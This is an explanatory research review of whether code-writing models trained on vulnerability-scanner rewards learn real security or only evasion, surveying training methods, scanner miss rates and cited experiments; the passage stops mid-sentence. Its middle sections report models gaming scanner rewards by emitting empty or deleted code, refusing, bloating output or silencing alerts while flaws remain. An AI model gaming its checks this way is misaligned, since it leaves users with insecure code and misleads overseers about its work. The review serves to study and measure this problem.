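# Do models optimized against vulnerability scanners learn evasion rather than security?

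## What does training against a vulnerability scanner mean?

Training against a vulnerability scanner means using the scanner's reports to decide what kind of code a language model should become more likely to write. A scanner, or static analyzer, is a program that checks source code without running it and raises an alert wherever the code matches one of its rules. Widely used scanners include CodeQL, Semgrep and Bandit. Scanners are fast and cheap, and many software teams already run them on code that people write, so their alerts are an obvious training signal. But scanners miss many flaws, so a model can get a clean report without writing secure code. How often optimization pushes models to do this is an open question.

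### Vulnerabilities and the CWE catalogue

A vulnerability is roughly a flaw that an attacker can use. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions of *vulnerability*, most of which describe a weakness that someone could exploit or trigger. Security researchers also distinguish a vulnerability, which is in one particular product, from a weakness, which is the type of mistake that made it possible and which occurs in thousands of products.

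The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public catalogue of those types of mistake, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains with outside contributors. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, it grew out of an earlier list that sorted more than 1,500 real vulnerabilities into about 290 types. MITRE's *CWE List Version 5.0* now has 956 entries. Scanner rules usually carry a CWE number, and so do many of the tasks researchers use to test code-writing models.

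CWE-89, SQL injection, is a good one to keep in mind. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks it second. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database, and the flaw arises when a program builds the question by pasting in text that a user typed. MITRE's *CWE-89* entry gives the example of a site that looks up a user's own items by name, with a line much like this:

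```
query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + userName +
        "' AND itemname = '" + itemName + "'"
```

This works with an ordinary item name, but a quotation mark in the typed text ends the name early, and the database reads whatever follows as part of the command. An attacker who adds a condition that is always true gets back everybody's items. The standard fix is a parameterized query: the program sends the command with a placeholder and sends the typed text separately, so the database never treats that text as a command. The two versions behave identically until somebody searches for an item with an apostrophe in its name, so both tend to pass ordinary functional tests.

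### Two ways of scanning

Some scanner rules match patterns in the code. Bandit's *B608* rule, for instance, looks for SQL-like strings that the program assembles from pieces. It would flag the line above. It would also flag a query that the program assembles from its own fixed, harmless values, because the rule checks how the code is written, not where the data comes from. Bandit marks such alerts as low confidence by default.

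Other rules follow data through the program, a technique called taint tracking. As Semgrep's documentation describes it, the rule writer lists the sources, where untrusted data enters; the sinks, where it could do damage; and the sanitizers, the functions that make it safe. The scanner raises an alert when it finds a path from a source to a sink with no sanitizer on the way. In the SQL example, the source is the search box and the sink is the call that runs the query. Taint also spreads as the data changes. *About data flow analysis*, part of GitHub's documentation for CodeQL, gives an example in which x is untrusted and the program computes y = x + 1, so y is untrusted too.

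Taint tracking is the more discriminating method, but it also has gaps. According to GitHub, these include library functions whose source code is unavailable, behaviour determined only at run time, and variables that share the same memory. The free version of Semgrep tracks taint only within a single function, and tracking across functions is a paid feature. For SQL injection, MITRE warns that a scanner may raise a false alarm because it fails to detect that the program already validates its input. It may also miss a real flaw because it fails to detect that a custom function or outside library runs SQL commands.

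Some flaws leave little for a scanner to match. If a page never checks whether the user may see it, the problem is missing code, so there is no dangerous line to flag. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) notes that pattern-based rules cannot detect missing authorization checks or mistakes in business logic. Missing authorization is fourth in MITRE's 2025 ranking of software weaknesses.

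### Counting a scanner's errors

A needless alert is a false positive and a missed flaw is a false negative. Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, provide a small set of real counts. They took programs from a Mistral model after fine-tuning for security, judged a random sample by hand, and compared their own verdicts with those of several checkers. For Bearer, another scanner, the result was this (they describe a sample of 44, but the counts add up to 42):

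| | Program is insecure | Program is secure |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer raises an alert | 9 (true positives) | 6 (false positives) |
| Bearer raises no alert | 12 (false negatives) | 15 (true negatives) |

Recall is the share of insecure programs that the scanner flags, here 9 of 21, or 43%. Precision is the share of flagged programs that are insecure, here 9 of 15, or 60%. A checker can score well on one measure and still be poor. On the same programs, CodeQL raised only two alerts, both correct, for a precision of 100% and a recall of about 10%. A Llama language model used as a checker flagged every program, so it had perfect recall but did not distinguish secure programs from insecure ones.

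The bottom row matters most for training because it covers the programs a scanner would approve. Bearer approved 27 programs, of which 12 (44%) were insecure, compared with 50% of the whole sample. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates that a clean report can be weak evidence of security.

### Where a scanner's verdict enters training

A language model writes code piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on its weights. Training changes these weights. Three training methods are relevant here, and each can use a scanner.

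In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example programs and adjust the model's weights to make it more likely to produce similar ones. They can use the scanner to filter the examples, removing any program it flags. Programs with flaws the scanner misses remain in the training data.

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same task, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common version, raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It measures both changes against a frozen copy of the original model, which discourages the new model from drifting too far. The pairs can be labeled with a vulnerability scanner, so that a program without alerts is preferred to a flagged one.

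In reinforcement learning the model writes its own programs during training, each program receives a score, and the weights move towards whatever scored well. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several programs for one task and compares them with each other:

advantage = (program's score − group average) ÷ group's standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. With a scanner reward, the scanner's report determines all or part of the score. Suppose the model writes four versions of the item search, and each scores 1 if the scanner finds nothing and 0 if it flags something. If three are clean, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each clean version has an advantage of about +0.58 and the flagged one about −1.73. One clean version might use a parameterized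 query, another might still let typed text into the command by a route the scanner's rules do not cover, and the third might contain no query at all. All three would get the same advantage. Adding a functional test to the score would penalize the version with no query, but it would probably not catch the vulnerable one.

Developers can also use a scanner to steer a model without changing its weights. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep each time the model finished a line. When an alert appeared, their software deleted the flagged code, gave the model the scanner's message and let it continue from there. Such experiments help show how a model responds to an alert, but they are weaker evidence about training because nothing carries over to the next program.

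### Other ways to check security

If the scanner that guided a model also grades it, the evaluation is circular. A fair evaluation needs a check that played no part in training or steering the model. A second scanner is the easiest check to add, but it may not be very independent of the first. Lunghi and colleagues note that Semgrep and Bandit share rules for the patterns that dominated the study's tasks.

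Their study also used the three main alternatives, each on a different set of tasks. The first is a language-model judge, which reads the program and decides whether anyone could exploit it. A judge can consider flaws that no rule covers, but its verdicts are hard to verify. When two experts labelled the same 50 programs to validate this judge, they agreed on only 33. The second is a hidden security test, which runs the code on hostile input and checks that it behaves safely. The third and most concrete is a live exploit, in which researchers start the finished application and attack it. A successful attack proves that the application is insecure, but failed attacks don't rule out others that would work. An application that never starts will also survive every attack, so researchers pair security checks with functional tests and report the working-and-secure rate, the share of programs that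 do the task and pass the security check.

### What can become of a flagged program

Optimization could have one of four results for the item search code that triggered the alert. The model may have fixed the code by switching to a parameterized query. It may have produced a silenced alert, where the alert disappears but typed text still reaches the database as a command. It may have broken the program or emptied it. Or it may have changed nothing, so the alert is still there. A scanner alone can identify only the last of these.

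Emptying does happen in practice. Dai and colleagues show one program in which a method for making generated code safer left only the import lines and the function's declaration. They also inspected programs by one model that had worked before such methods were applied, but afterwards passed the scanner and no longer worked. Depending on the method, between 60% and 92% of these had lost the code that caused the alert.

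Lunghi and colleagues sort the results of steering into nearly the same groups, which they label Solved, Silenced, Broke and Did nothing, plus Already broken for programs that did not work to begin with. Silenced applies to any working program whose alert has gone but which is still insecure. Because the security verdict covers the whole program, a program counts as Silenced even if the model properly repaired the flagged line and an unrelated flaw remains elsewhere. The Silenced count is therefore an upper limit on how often a flagged flaw remained but the scanner no longer detected it.

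### Three claims that need different evidence

People who worry about scanner rewards often treat three separate claims as one. One claim is that scanners overstate security. This concerns measurement, and it can be true even of code that no one has optimized. Researchers can test it by comparing the scanner's results with an independent check on the same programs.

Another claim is that the model intends to deceive, meaning that it knows the code is flawed and hides the flaw from the scanner. Even a large number of flaws cannot establish this. In the GRPO example, arithmetic alone made the flawed version more probable, and the same would happen in a model with no concept of a scanner. Showing intent would require other evidence, such as written reasoning in which the model identifies the flaw and decides to disguise it.

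The title question is mainly about whether training against a scanner raises the rate of unflagged flaws. "Evasion" here means that rise and implies nothing about motive. A drop in the scanner's recall, the share of insecure programs it flags, does not by itself show evasion. Suppose 40 of 100 working programs are insecure and a scanner flags 20 of the 40. If training leads the model to fix every flaw of the flagged kind and changes nothing else, 20 insecure programs remain and the scanner flags none of them. Recall has fallen from 50% to zero, but the model has not learned evasion, because the number of unflagged insecure programs is still 20. If the model instead fixes ten of the flagged programs and silences the alert on the other ten, 30 insecure programs remain, all unflagged. That is evasion, because the unflagged number rose from 20 to 30, even though the code is safer overall than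 it was before.

The scanner can report 100 clean programs whether the model has learned to write secure code or to evade the scanner. Distinguishing the two requires an independent check on the same tasks before and after training, with flaws the scanner missed counted as a share of all working programs. Ideally, the test would also include a comparison model that had similar training without the scanner reward.

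## Which training methods use scanner verdicts?

Researchers have used scanner verdicts in supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and they often report large gains. But most of these experiments used the same scanner for training and evaluation, so we can't tell from them whether flaws the scanner misses became more common. PurpCode, a system from the University of Illinois, is the main exception. Its gains carried over to a second scanner but were much smaller on a test that also ran the code.

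### Screening example programs

Good examples of secure code are scarce and preparing them by hand takes a lot of work, so *HexaCoder* (Hajipour, Schönherr et al., 2024) generates them automatically. As Hajipour explains in a thesis, it combines strong language models with a security oracle (an automatic checker) to produce pairs of vulnerable and secure programs for fine-tuning. *Secure-Instruct* (Li, 2025) takes a similar approach, using SonarQube and CodeQL to screen programs written by a language model. Developers can extend such a data set to a new type of flaw without finding real examples in public code, as long as the scanners have a rule for it.

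*PurpCode* (Liu, Diwan and colleagues, 2025) also begins with a screening stage. A model wrote eight answers to each prompt, guided by hints about the security rules that applied. Automatic checks then tested the answers, and if any passed, one became a training example. For code security, the check was Amazon's scanner, CodeGuru. The training example left out the hints about specific flaws, so the model had to learn to recall the rules itself.

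### Improving preference pairs

Saqib, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used scanners less directly. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* introduces DiSCo, a set of about 10,000 Python preference pairs, and a training method called Localized Preference Optimization (LPO). GPT-4o wrote both sides of every pair. Each prompt described a security problem from MITRE's catalogue or the documentation of CodeQL and Bandit, and asked for a vulnerable program, a fixed version with minimal changes and a short explanation of each. In one pair, the vulnerable program fetches a web page using an obsolete encryption protocol and doesn't verify the site's certificate. The fixed version verifies the certificate and adds a timeout.

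GPT-4o, not a scanner, decided which program counted as secure. CodeQL and Bandit then flagged security issues in 37.4% of the supposedly secure programs. GPT-4o revised its code once in response to the alerts, which cut the share to 12.7%. The researchers left the remaining flagged programs in the data as preferred answers.

The two programs in a pair are mostly identical. On average, only about 16% of the vulnerable program and 26% of the secure one bears on the flaw. Ordinary preference training spreads its signal over everything, whereas LPO marks the tokens (the small pieces in which a model writes text) that appear in only one version, and compares those:

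```
Δ = (β ÷ length of secure program) × log-probability of its marked tokens
  − (β ÷ length of vulnerable program) × log-probability of its marked tokens

loss = −[ log σ(Δ − γ)
          + α × log-probability of the secure program's unmarked tokens ]
```

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and training minimizes the average loss over all pairs. This raises Δ, making the secure edits more probable relative to the vulnerable ones, and γ sets the target margin. The α term keeps training the model to write the rest of the program. The researchers used β = 10, γ = 5.4 and α = 0.05. The formula doesn't include a scanner, so the scanners influence the model only through the data.

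Four models of 2.7 to 7 billion parameters went through supervised fine-tuning on the secure programs, then LPO. The best result was for StarCoder2 on SecurityEval, a set of 121 Python completion tasks checked with CodeQL and Bandit. The share of programs with at least one alert fell from 56.3% to 11.4%. On a separate set of coding tasks, the pass rate rose from 33.2% to 38.9%.

Saqib and colleagues also varied how much scanner feedback went into the data, which gives a rare view of what the scanners contributed:

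| Version of DiSCo | Preferred programs with issues | StarCoder2's test programs with alerts | Coding tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scanner feedback | 37.4% | 30.7% | 36.1% |
| One revision (standard) | 12.7% | 11.4% | 38.9% |
| One revision, flagged programs removed | 0% | 11.7% | 37.9% |
| Three revisions | 9.4% | 12.2% | 36.5% |

One round of feedback cut the alert rate by almost two thirds, and further cleaning did not lower it any more. The researchers blame over-engineering. In their example, a program passes a filename directly to a system command, which lets an attacker inject commands. Two more revisions remove that flaw but also add quotation marks meant for a command shell that the program no longer uses, so the program would fail to find a file with a space in its name.

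The trained models still often wrote passwords directly into their code. The researchers think this is because the preferred programs, GPT-4o's supposedly secure ones, contained such passwords. Scanners could detect these, but the models could also learn flaws from GPT-4o's programs that neither scanner detects, and those flaws would not affect any number in the table.

### Rewarding a clean report

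REAL is the simplest example of a scanner reward combined with functional tests. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, built their own scanner for it, having found CodeQL ineffective on their main set of tasks. It covers 18 CWE types and mostly relies on taint tracking. They designed it to catch more flaws than existing scanners, even at some cost in precision. The reward has two terms:

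```
r_quality  = 1 if the scanner raises no alert, otherwise 0
r_function = share of unit tests that the program passes
reward     = α × r_quality + (1 − α) × r_function
```

Code that doesn't run scores −1. The paper describes the two terms as averaged, which corresponds to α = 0.5. A program that passes every test but triggers an alert then scores 0.5, and so does one that runs without an alert but fails every test. A program that passes every test and has a flaw the scanner misses scores the full 1.

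They trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the model. One set of tasks, SecCodePLT+, covers many types of flaw, with 655 tasks for training and 164 for testing. Another, SafeSQL, has 339 and 85 tasks about SQL injection. For the largest model on SecCodePLT+, the results were:

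| Reward | Passes unit tests | No alert | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% |
| Unit tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% |
| Scanner only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% |
| Both | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% |

The combined reward works better than either term alone. On SafeSQL, training the same model only on unit tests, without the scanner, cut the share of programs without alerts from 88% to 6%. With the combined reward, the share was 100%. Yao and colleagues also tracked their smallest model on one SafeSQL task during training. It first pasted the user's input into the query but later used a parameterized query, so at least some of the improvement was real.

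However, the scanner that supplied the reward also produced the "No alert" column. This also weakens a comparison with another reward, based on security tests that run the code. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 31.7% in the "Both" column when trained with the test-based reward and 61.6% when trained with the scanner reward, but the scanner graded both versions, and only the second had trained on its verdicts.

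*SecureCodeRL* uses a similar formula but tells us much less about security. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, trained DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on competitive-programming problems with the reward

R = 0.6 × R_func + 0.4 × R_sec

where R_sec is 1 if Bandit finds nothing and drops when it reports problems. R_func gives partial credit: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 if the program runs, 0.6 if it prints something and up to 1 as it passes more tests. The best version raised the share of valid programs from 45% to 60%, and on one of 20 test prompts its program passed at least one test.

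Bandit raised no alert on any program from any version in that evaluation, including the baseline that had not gone through reinforcement learning. R_sec was therefore always 1, so the experiment cannot show what a model learns from the security term. More than half of the baseline's programs were not valid Python, yet all of them counted as clean. One reason for the lack of alerts is that the tasks called for programs that read numbers and print an answer, which offer few chances to write a vulnerability. A cruder text-pattern check, which was not part of the reward, found more suspicious code in the best version. Sijwali and Saha attribute this to longer and more varied programs, but they give no figures, so the result is weak evidence either way.

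### CodeGuru as a contest referee

PurpCode and a code refiner from Carnegie Mellon University came out of the Amazon Nova AI Challenge, a contest in which university teams attacked and defended code-writing models. The contest used CodeGuru to determine whether the code was vulnerable, so the defending teams had good reason to optimize for its verdicts.

After the screening stage, Liu and colleagues trained PurpCode with GRPO. The data included about 78,000 prompts meant to draw out vulnerable code, along with ordinary coding tasks, security questions and malicious requests. On the code-security prompts, clean code scored 1, a refusal without code scored 0.8 and flagged code scored 0. If the model answers a prompt four times, with one clean program, one refusal and two flagged programs, the average score is 0.45. GRPO encourages answers that score above the average, so it encourages the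 refusal as well as the clean program, though less strongly. Even so, on separate sets of harmless requests, the finished 14-billion-parameter model refused less often than the original.

Only the ordinary coding tasks had functional tests, so a program written for a code-security prompt could receive the full reward without doing what the user asked. The researchers built the code-security prompts only from programs in which CodeGuru confirmed a flaw, which were 7,288 of 91,974 candidates. Many of the rejected programs may have been harmless, but the filter removed any whose flaws CodeGuru could not detect. The researchers also told the model in its training instructions that "all code snippets in your response will be checked by static analyzers".

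In *Secure and Useful Models are Reasonable*, Naik, Xie and colleagues on the Carnegie Mellon team, Purpl3pwn3rs, describe training a separate model to repair finished programs. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, which Amazon supplied for the contest, on 32,000 pairs of vulnerable and repaired programs, all checked with CodeGuru, plus 3,000 secure programs that needed no repair. They then trained it further with GRPO. If CodeGuru raised no alert on the repaired program, the reward depended on a language model's rating of how thorough the repair was and how well it preserved the program's function. A program that still had an alert earned little or no reward.

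To find harder cases, the team trained an attacking model to write programs that the refiner could not repair. This produced 52,000 more training examples. But the attacker was counted as successful only if CodeGuru still raised an alert after the repair. If the repair left a flaw that CodeGuru missed, the refiner was counted as successful, so the search could not find the failures most relevant to this report.

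Reinforcement learning raised the refiner's reported fix rate from 31% to 97% on programs from the attacking model, and from 46% to 85% on programs from the final tournament. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given written security guidelines but no special training, reached 16% and 60% respectively. The fix rate is the share of repaired programs on which CodeGuru raises no alert, so it would rise whether the refiner learned to fix vulnerabilities or only to silence alerts.

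Some researchers doubt that scanners make good rewards. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a language model to judge the code instead. They argue that scanners miss flaws outside their rules, run too slowly and often need complete programs that compile. Speed seems the easiest of these problems to fix. Liu and colleagues could check thousands of programs in under a minute by sending them to CodeGuru in batches, but batching doesn't help a scanner find the flaws it misses.

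These are all research models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, and they may not reflect how frontier models are trained. Naik and colleagues write that production systems use richer security signals, including expert review and tests that run the code, but they give no example of such a system.

### How models gamed the rewards

Several models learned to avoid alerts in the easiest way, by producing no code. When Yao and colleagues rewarded only clean reports in early experiments, their model produced empty programs or nothing but comments. Liu and colleagues' model learned to answer without code, which always counted as secure, so they gave refusals only partial credit. The first version of the refiner's reward gave 1 for a clean program and 0 for a flagged one, and the model soon began deleting all the code.

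Naik and colleagues first rewarded repairs that resembled a reference solution, but there are many valid ways to fix a program, and learning stalled. The language-model judge worked better, but the refiner's answers became so long that some never finished. The team then added penalties for length. Outputs from the model that wrote the initial answers also grew much longer, and the researchers observed that longer outputs tended to trigger fewer alerts. They don't explain why. The extra code might contain real safeguards, or it might make flaws harder for the scanner to trace.

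Saqib and colleagues report that without the α term, models tend to produce broken or incoherent code that scanners can mistake for secure code. In their test of StarCoder2, removing the term lowered the alert rate from 11.4% to 8.0%, which would look like an improvement on its own, but it also lowered the pass rate on coding tasks from 38.9% to 27.4%.

These problems are easy to notice because the code is missing, broken or bloated, but a working program with a silenced alert looks like a success. Of the scanner rewards described here, only the refiner's also included a security judgement from another source, a language model. Yao and colleagues warn that models can "exploit patterns in the rules to evade detection", but only about competing methods that apply security rules while the model writes. They did not test whether it happened with their own reward.

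### Did the training scanner also grade the test?

For four of the five systems with detailed results, the answer is yes:

| System | Scanner used in training | Security check in the test |
|---|---|---|
| LPO | CodeQL and Bandit | CodeQL and Bandit |
| REAL | Its own scanner | The same scanner |
| SecureCodeRL | Bandit | Bandit, with text patterns as a rough extra |
| Purpl3pwn3rs refiner | CodeGuru | CodeGuru |
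| PurpCode | CodeGuru | CodeGuru, CodeQL, or CodeQL plus tests that run the code |

New test tasks do not solve this problem. Saqib and colleagues removed from DiSCo every CWE type that appears in two of their test sets, then retrained StarCoder2. The alert rate on SecurityEval still fell from 56.3% to 16.6%, which is good evidence that the model had not simply memorized fixes for particular types of flaw. But CodeQL and Bandit also graded that test, and they can miss the same kind of flaw on new tasks as on old ones.

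PurpCode's mixture of checks makes it more informative. The version of *PurpCode* in the contest's proceedings gives results for the original model, after the screening stage and after reinforcement learning, at two model sizes. Each figure is the share of answers that passed:

| Test and grader | 14 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval (CodeGuru) | 64.9 → 68.2 → 76.6% | 64.8 → 68.5 → 80.8% |
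| Contest attacks (CodeGuru) | 47.9 → 59.1 → 79.3% | 45.8 → 63.2 → 77.6% |
| CodeLMSec (CodeQL) | 39.6 → 54.7 → 98.4% | 29.2 → 71.4 → 94.8% |
| CWEval, Python (CodeQL and running the code) | 48 → 52 → 52% | 40 → 40 → 48% |

The model's CodeQL results improved the most, whereas they should have improved little if it had only learned quirks of CodeGuru. This is real evidence against evasion of one scanner, but weaker evidence about flaws that both scanners miss. CodeQL was also not completely separate from the training, since the researchers had used it to identify flaw types in the programs behind their prompts.

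CodeLMSec also has no functional test. SafeCoder, an earlier method for training models to write secure code, scored 97.9% on CodeLMSec with the same 14-billion-parameter model. On CWEval, where a program must both work and be secure, SafeCoder scored only 20%, down from the original model's 48%. Liu and colleagues conclude that much of its apparent security came from refusing requests. PurpCode avoided that drop but gained little on CWEval. The CWEval scores are all multiples of 4%, which suggests 25 tasks, so reinforcement learning and screening together probably added one working and secure program for the smaller model and two for the larger.

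The ranking against other models also changes. The larger PurpCode model beat Claude Sonnet 4 on CyberSecEval by 80.8% to 67.9%, but lost on CWEval by 48% to 76%. The PurpCode paper attributes the loss to the model's weaker general coding ability, which is plausible because the original model scored only 40%. But a program can fail CWEval because it doesn't work or because it is insecure, and the published scores don't separate the two, so they can't confirm this explanation or show the rate of unflagged flaws.

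## When do scanners stay silent about real flaws?

In tests on real, human-written code, even the best scanners miss about half of the known flaws, and many miss nearly all of them. The rate depends heavily on what researchers count as finding a flaw. Scanners miss some flaws because they have no rule for them, or because the flaw is a missing check, which leaves nothing to match. They miss others because they lack information about outside libraries or never finish their analysis. An alert can also disappear while the flaw is still there.

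### Miss rates on known flaws

Researchers usually measure misses using known flaws. They pick vulnerabilities from public records such as the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list, then run the scanner on the version of the program from before the repair. It is hard to tell whether any of the alerts refers to the known flaw. A large program can trigger thousands of alerts, so most studies use a shortcut based on where the alerts are.

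*Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (Tang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) tested scanners on 20,000 snapshots of C and C++ projects from 2016 to 2025, half from before a security fix and half from after. The scanners were three releases of CodeQL, three releases of Infer (an open-source scanner from Meta) and one Semgrep setup. A vulnerable snapshot counted as found if the scanner raised at least one qualifying alert in the changed files linked to that case. The alert did not have to name the right type of flaw or point to the right line.

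| Scanner | Vulnerable snapshots with an alert | Fixed snapshots with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, 2021 release | 7.1% | 7.5% |
| CodeQL, 2024 release | 13.1% | 13.0% |
| CodeQL, 2026 release | 20.7% | 21.3% |
| Infer, 2021 release | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Infer, 2024 release | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Infer, 2026 release | 8.5% | 8.9% |
| Semgrep | 46.5% | 47.9% |

By this measure, the scanners missed between 53% and 96% of the vulnerable snapshots. They also flagged repaired code about as often as vulnerable code, except for the 2024 release of Infer. CodeQL's recall almost tripled between 2021 and 2026, but only because it flagged more code of both kinds. Of the 15,597 snapshots on which the 2026 release raised no alert, 50.1% were vulnerable, compared with 50.0% of all the snapshots it scanned. A clean report therefore gave almost no information about whether the known flaw was present.

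Many of the alerts that counted as finds had little to do with the flaw. One generic rule produced 63% of Semgrep's qualifying alerts. Tang and colleagues also examined the projects where a scanner's score had dropped most sharply over the years, and found that only 6 of 39 CodeQL alerts and 2 of 620 Infer alerts were on a line that the fix changed. In one project, two Infer warnings about a value that the program never used counted as finds, although the fix added a size check in a different file.

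However, these numbers are only a rough guide to what the scanners can detect. The researchers inspected 20 pairs of vulnerable and fixed snapshots for Semgrep and found that 11 had been scored on completely different files. In some of those cases, Semgrep never scanned the flawed code. An alert on a fixed snapshot may also point to another real flaw. The study is good evidence that an alert somewhere in a changed file is a poor sign of a particular flaw, but weaker evidence about how many flaws the rules could catch.

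*IRIS* (Li, Dutta and Naik, 2024) used a stricter definition for Java, counting a flaw as found only if the scanner reported a data path through code that the developers later repaired. Its dataset, CWE-Bench-Java, has 120 confirmed vulnerabilities, each from a different project, and the projects average 300,000 lines of code. CodeQL found 27 of the 120 (22.5%), Snyk found 23, SpotBugs found 4 and Infer found none. Most of the flaws CodeQL found were path traversals, which let an attacker reach files outside the intended folder.

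Papers that introduce new scanners rarely report recall, the share of real flaws that a tool finds. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (Hermann, Peldszus and Berger, 2026) surveyed 246 analyzers and found only 39 papers that reported it, while 182 showed only that the tool could find some flaws. Only 11.8% of the papers claimed to have found a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit, and 18.3% reported vulnerabilities that developers had confirmed or that had received a CVE number. Because a scanner may find exploitable flaws that its creators never try to exploit, these percentages are not detection rates. They do show how little is known about how most scanners perform on real attacks.

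### What counts as finding a flaw

An earlier study of C analyzers shows how much results depend on the definition of detection. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner, 2022) ran six tools on 27 programs with 192 known flaws and scored the same alerts in four ways. In the table, "right class" means a broad group, such as memory errors, rather than an exact CWE type.

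| What counts as finding a flaw | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| An alert in at least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| An alert of the right class in at least one affected function | 70% | 57% |
| An alert in every affected function | 64% | 43% |
| An alert of the right class in every affected function | 80% | 69% |

An unnamed commercial product was the best single tool in every row. Its miss rate ranged from 47% to 80% depending only on the scoring definition. The loosest definition can count an unrelated alert that happens to be in the right function, while the strictest can reject a useful alert that leads a developer to one of several affected functions.

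The best combinations each used five tools and found 21 to 34 more flaws than the commercial tool alone, which the researchers report as a gain of 11 to 17 percentage points. (The third row of the table implies a larger gain, which doesn't match the 30 extra flaws they report for it.) The combinations also flagged about 15 percentage points more of all functions. Some of the gain under the looser definitions may be luck, since flagging more functions catches more vulnerable ones by chance.

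Lipp and colleagues scored whole functions because scanners tend to mark the place where a flaw takes effect, which may be several lines from the original mistake. For 92% of the 111 flaws they could check, both places were in the same function. Few alerts in the C and C++ study were on a changed line, but that count may leave out correct alerts on nearby lines.

Detection rates also depend on the test programs. Infer detected 79% of the flaws in an earlier evaluation on the Juliet Test Suite, a collection of artificial examples, but was among the three weakest tools on these real programs. Artificial flaws are often small changes to a single instruction, which makes them easier to spot. *Comparison of Static Application Security Testing Tools and Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scanners detected at most 44.4% of the vulnerabilities in real Java, C and Python repositories, and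 that many detected none.

On the other hand, miss rates measured on publicly reported flaws may be too high, because many projects already run scanners. Lipp and colleagues cite a survey in which 77% of open-source projects used at least one static analyzer. If developers fix what a scanner flags before release, the public record will contain a larger share of flaws that scanners miss. The rates also come mostly from large C and Java projects, whereas the reward experiments described earlier often used short programs, many of them in Python. Short programs are easier to analyze, so a scanner used as a reward may miss a different share of flaws.

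### Missing rules and missing checks

The simplest reason a scanner misses a flaw is that it has no rule for that type. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports that CodeQL covers only some of the 25 weaknesses that MITRE ranks as most dangerous. Together, the 246 analyzers in the survey by Hermann and colleagues can detect 161 of the more than 900 CWE entries in MITRE's list. That comparison overstates the gap, because some entries are too general for a single rule. But coverage is clearly uneven, since forty of the analyzers target buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for the data, while only a minority target security features such as access control.

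Sometimes a suitable rule exists but the scanner's setup leaves it out. *CauSec* (Khan, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers increased the number of flaws Semgrep detected from 26 to 76 out of 170 by editing its configuration. Miss rates and scanner rewards therefore depend on the set of rules as well as the scanner, so two teams that both train with Semgrep could be rewarding quite different code.

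Scanners can also miss flaws that they have rules for. The C study included 19 flaws in two classes, faulty control flow and poor handling of untrusted input. Four of the six tools had at least one rule for each class. The six tools together found two of the 19 flaws, counting only alerts that named the right class.

Missing checks are harder to cover with rules. Suppose the item-search site adds a page for viewing invoices. The program reads an invoice number from the web address, fetches the invoice with a parameterized query and displays it. It doesn't check whether the invoice belongs to the person asking, so any customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number.

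Taint tracking would follow the invoice number into the database query, but the placeholder makes it harmless in the query, so nothing there should trigger an SQL injection alert. A page that shows public product details could have nearly identical code and be secure. The difference is who should be allowed to see the data, which may not be specified anywhere in the code.

A scanner can detect a missing permission check if the project follows a fixed convention. For example, if every private page must call the same permission function, the developers can write a rule that flags any page that doesn't. A general-purpose rule set can't rely on such a convention because projects handle permissions differently.

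*SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about missing validation and missing authorization, and reports that scanners raised an alert of the right type on only 15% of the model-written programs that worked but failed a security test. *QLCoder* (2025), a system that generates CodeQL queries for known vulnerabilities, provides weak evidence that missing authorization is hard to detect. Its queries succeeded for 31 of 48 path traversal flaws and both SQL injection flaws, but for neither of the two missing authorization flaws. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, and the system succeeded on its only case of incorrect authorization, where a check exists but is wrong.

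Missing checks also cause memory errors. *Characterizing Buffer Overflow Vulnerabilities in Large C/C++ Projects* examined 159 vulnerable pieces of code from the Linux kernel, Mozilla and Xen. Most of the overflows came from missing or incorrect checks, and the two scanners in the study, Cppcheck and Flawfinder, were poor at detecting them. A scanner has more evidence here than in the invoice example because the dangerous write is visible, but it still has to determine how much data can arrive and whether an earlier check was sufficient.

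### Libraries, design choices and unfinished scans

Most programs use third-party libraries, and a scanner usually doesn't analyze the code inside them. Instead, it relies on specifications, which are short descriptions of what each library function does with data, including whether the function is a source or a sink. If a function's specification is missing, the scanner may lose track of the data or fail to recognize that the function is a sink.

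CodeQL has specifications for more than 360 popular Java library modules, but it can still miss flaws when it lacks the specifications it needs. Li and colleagues describe a flaw it missed for this reason. A Java scheduling library places a user's text in an error message and passes the message to another library, which can run part of it as code.

Their system, IRIS, tests how much this matters. It asks a language model to label which functions in a project are sources and sinks, then gives the labels to CodeQL. The model also filters the resulting alerts, but that step can only remove alerts, so any extra finds come from the search itself. With GPT-4, the system found about twice as many flaws:

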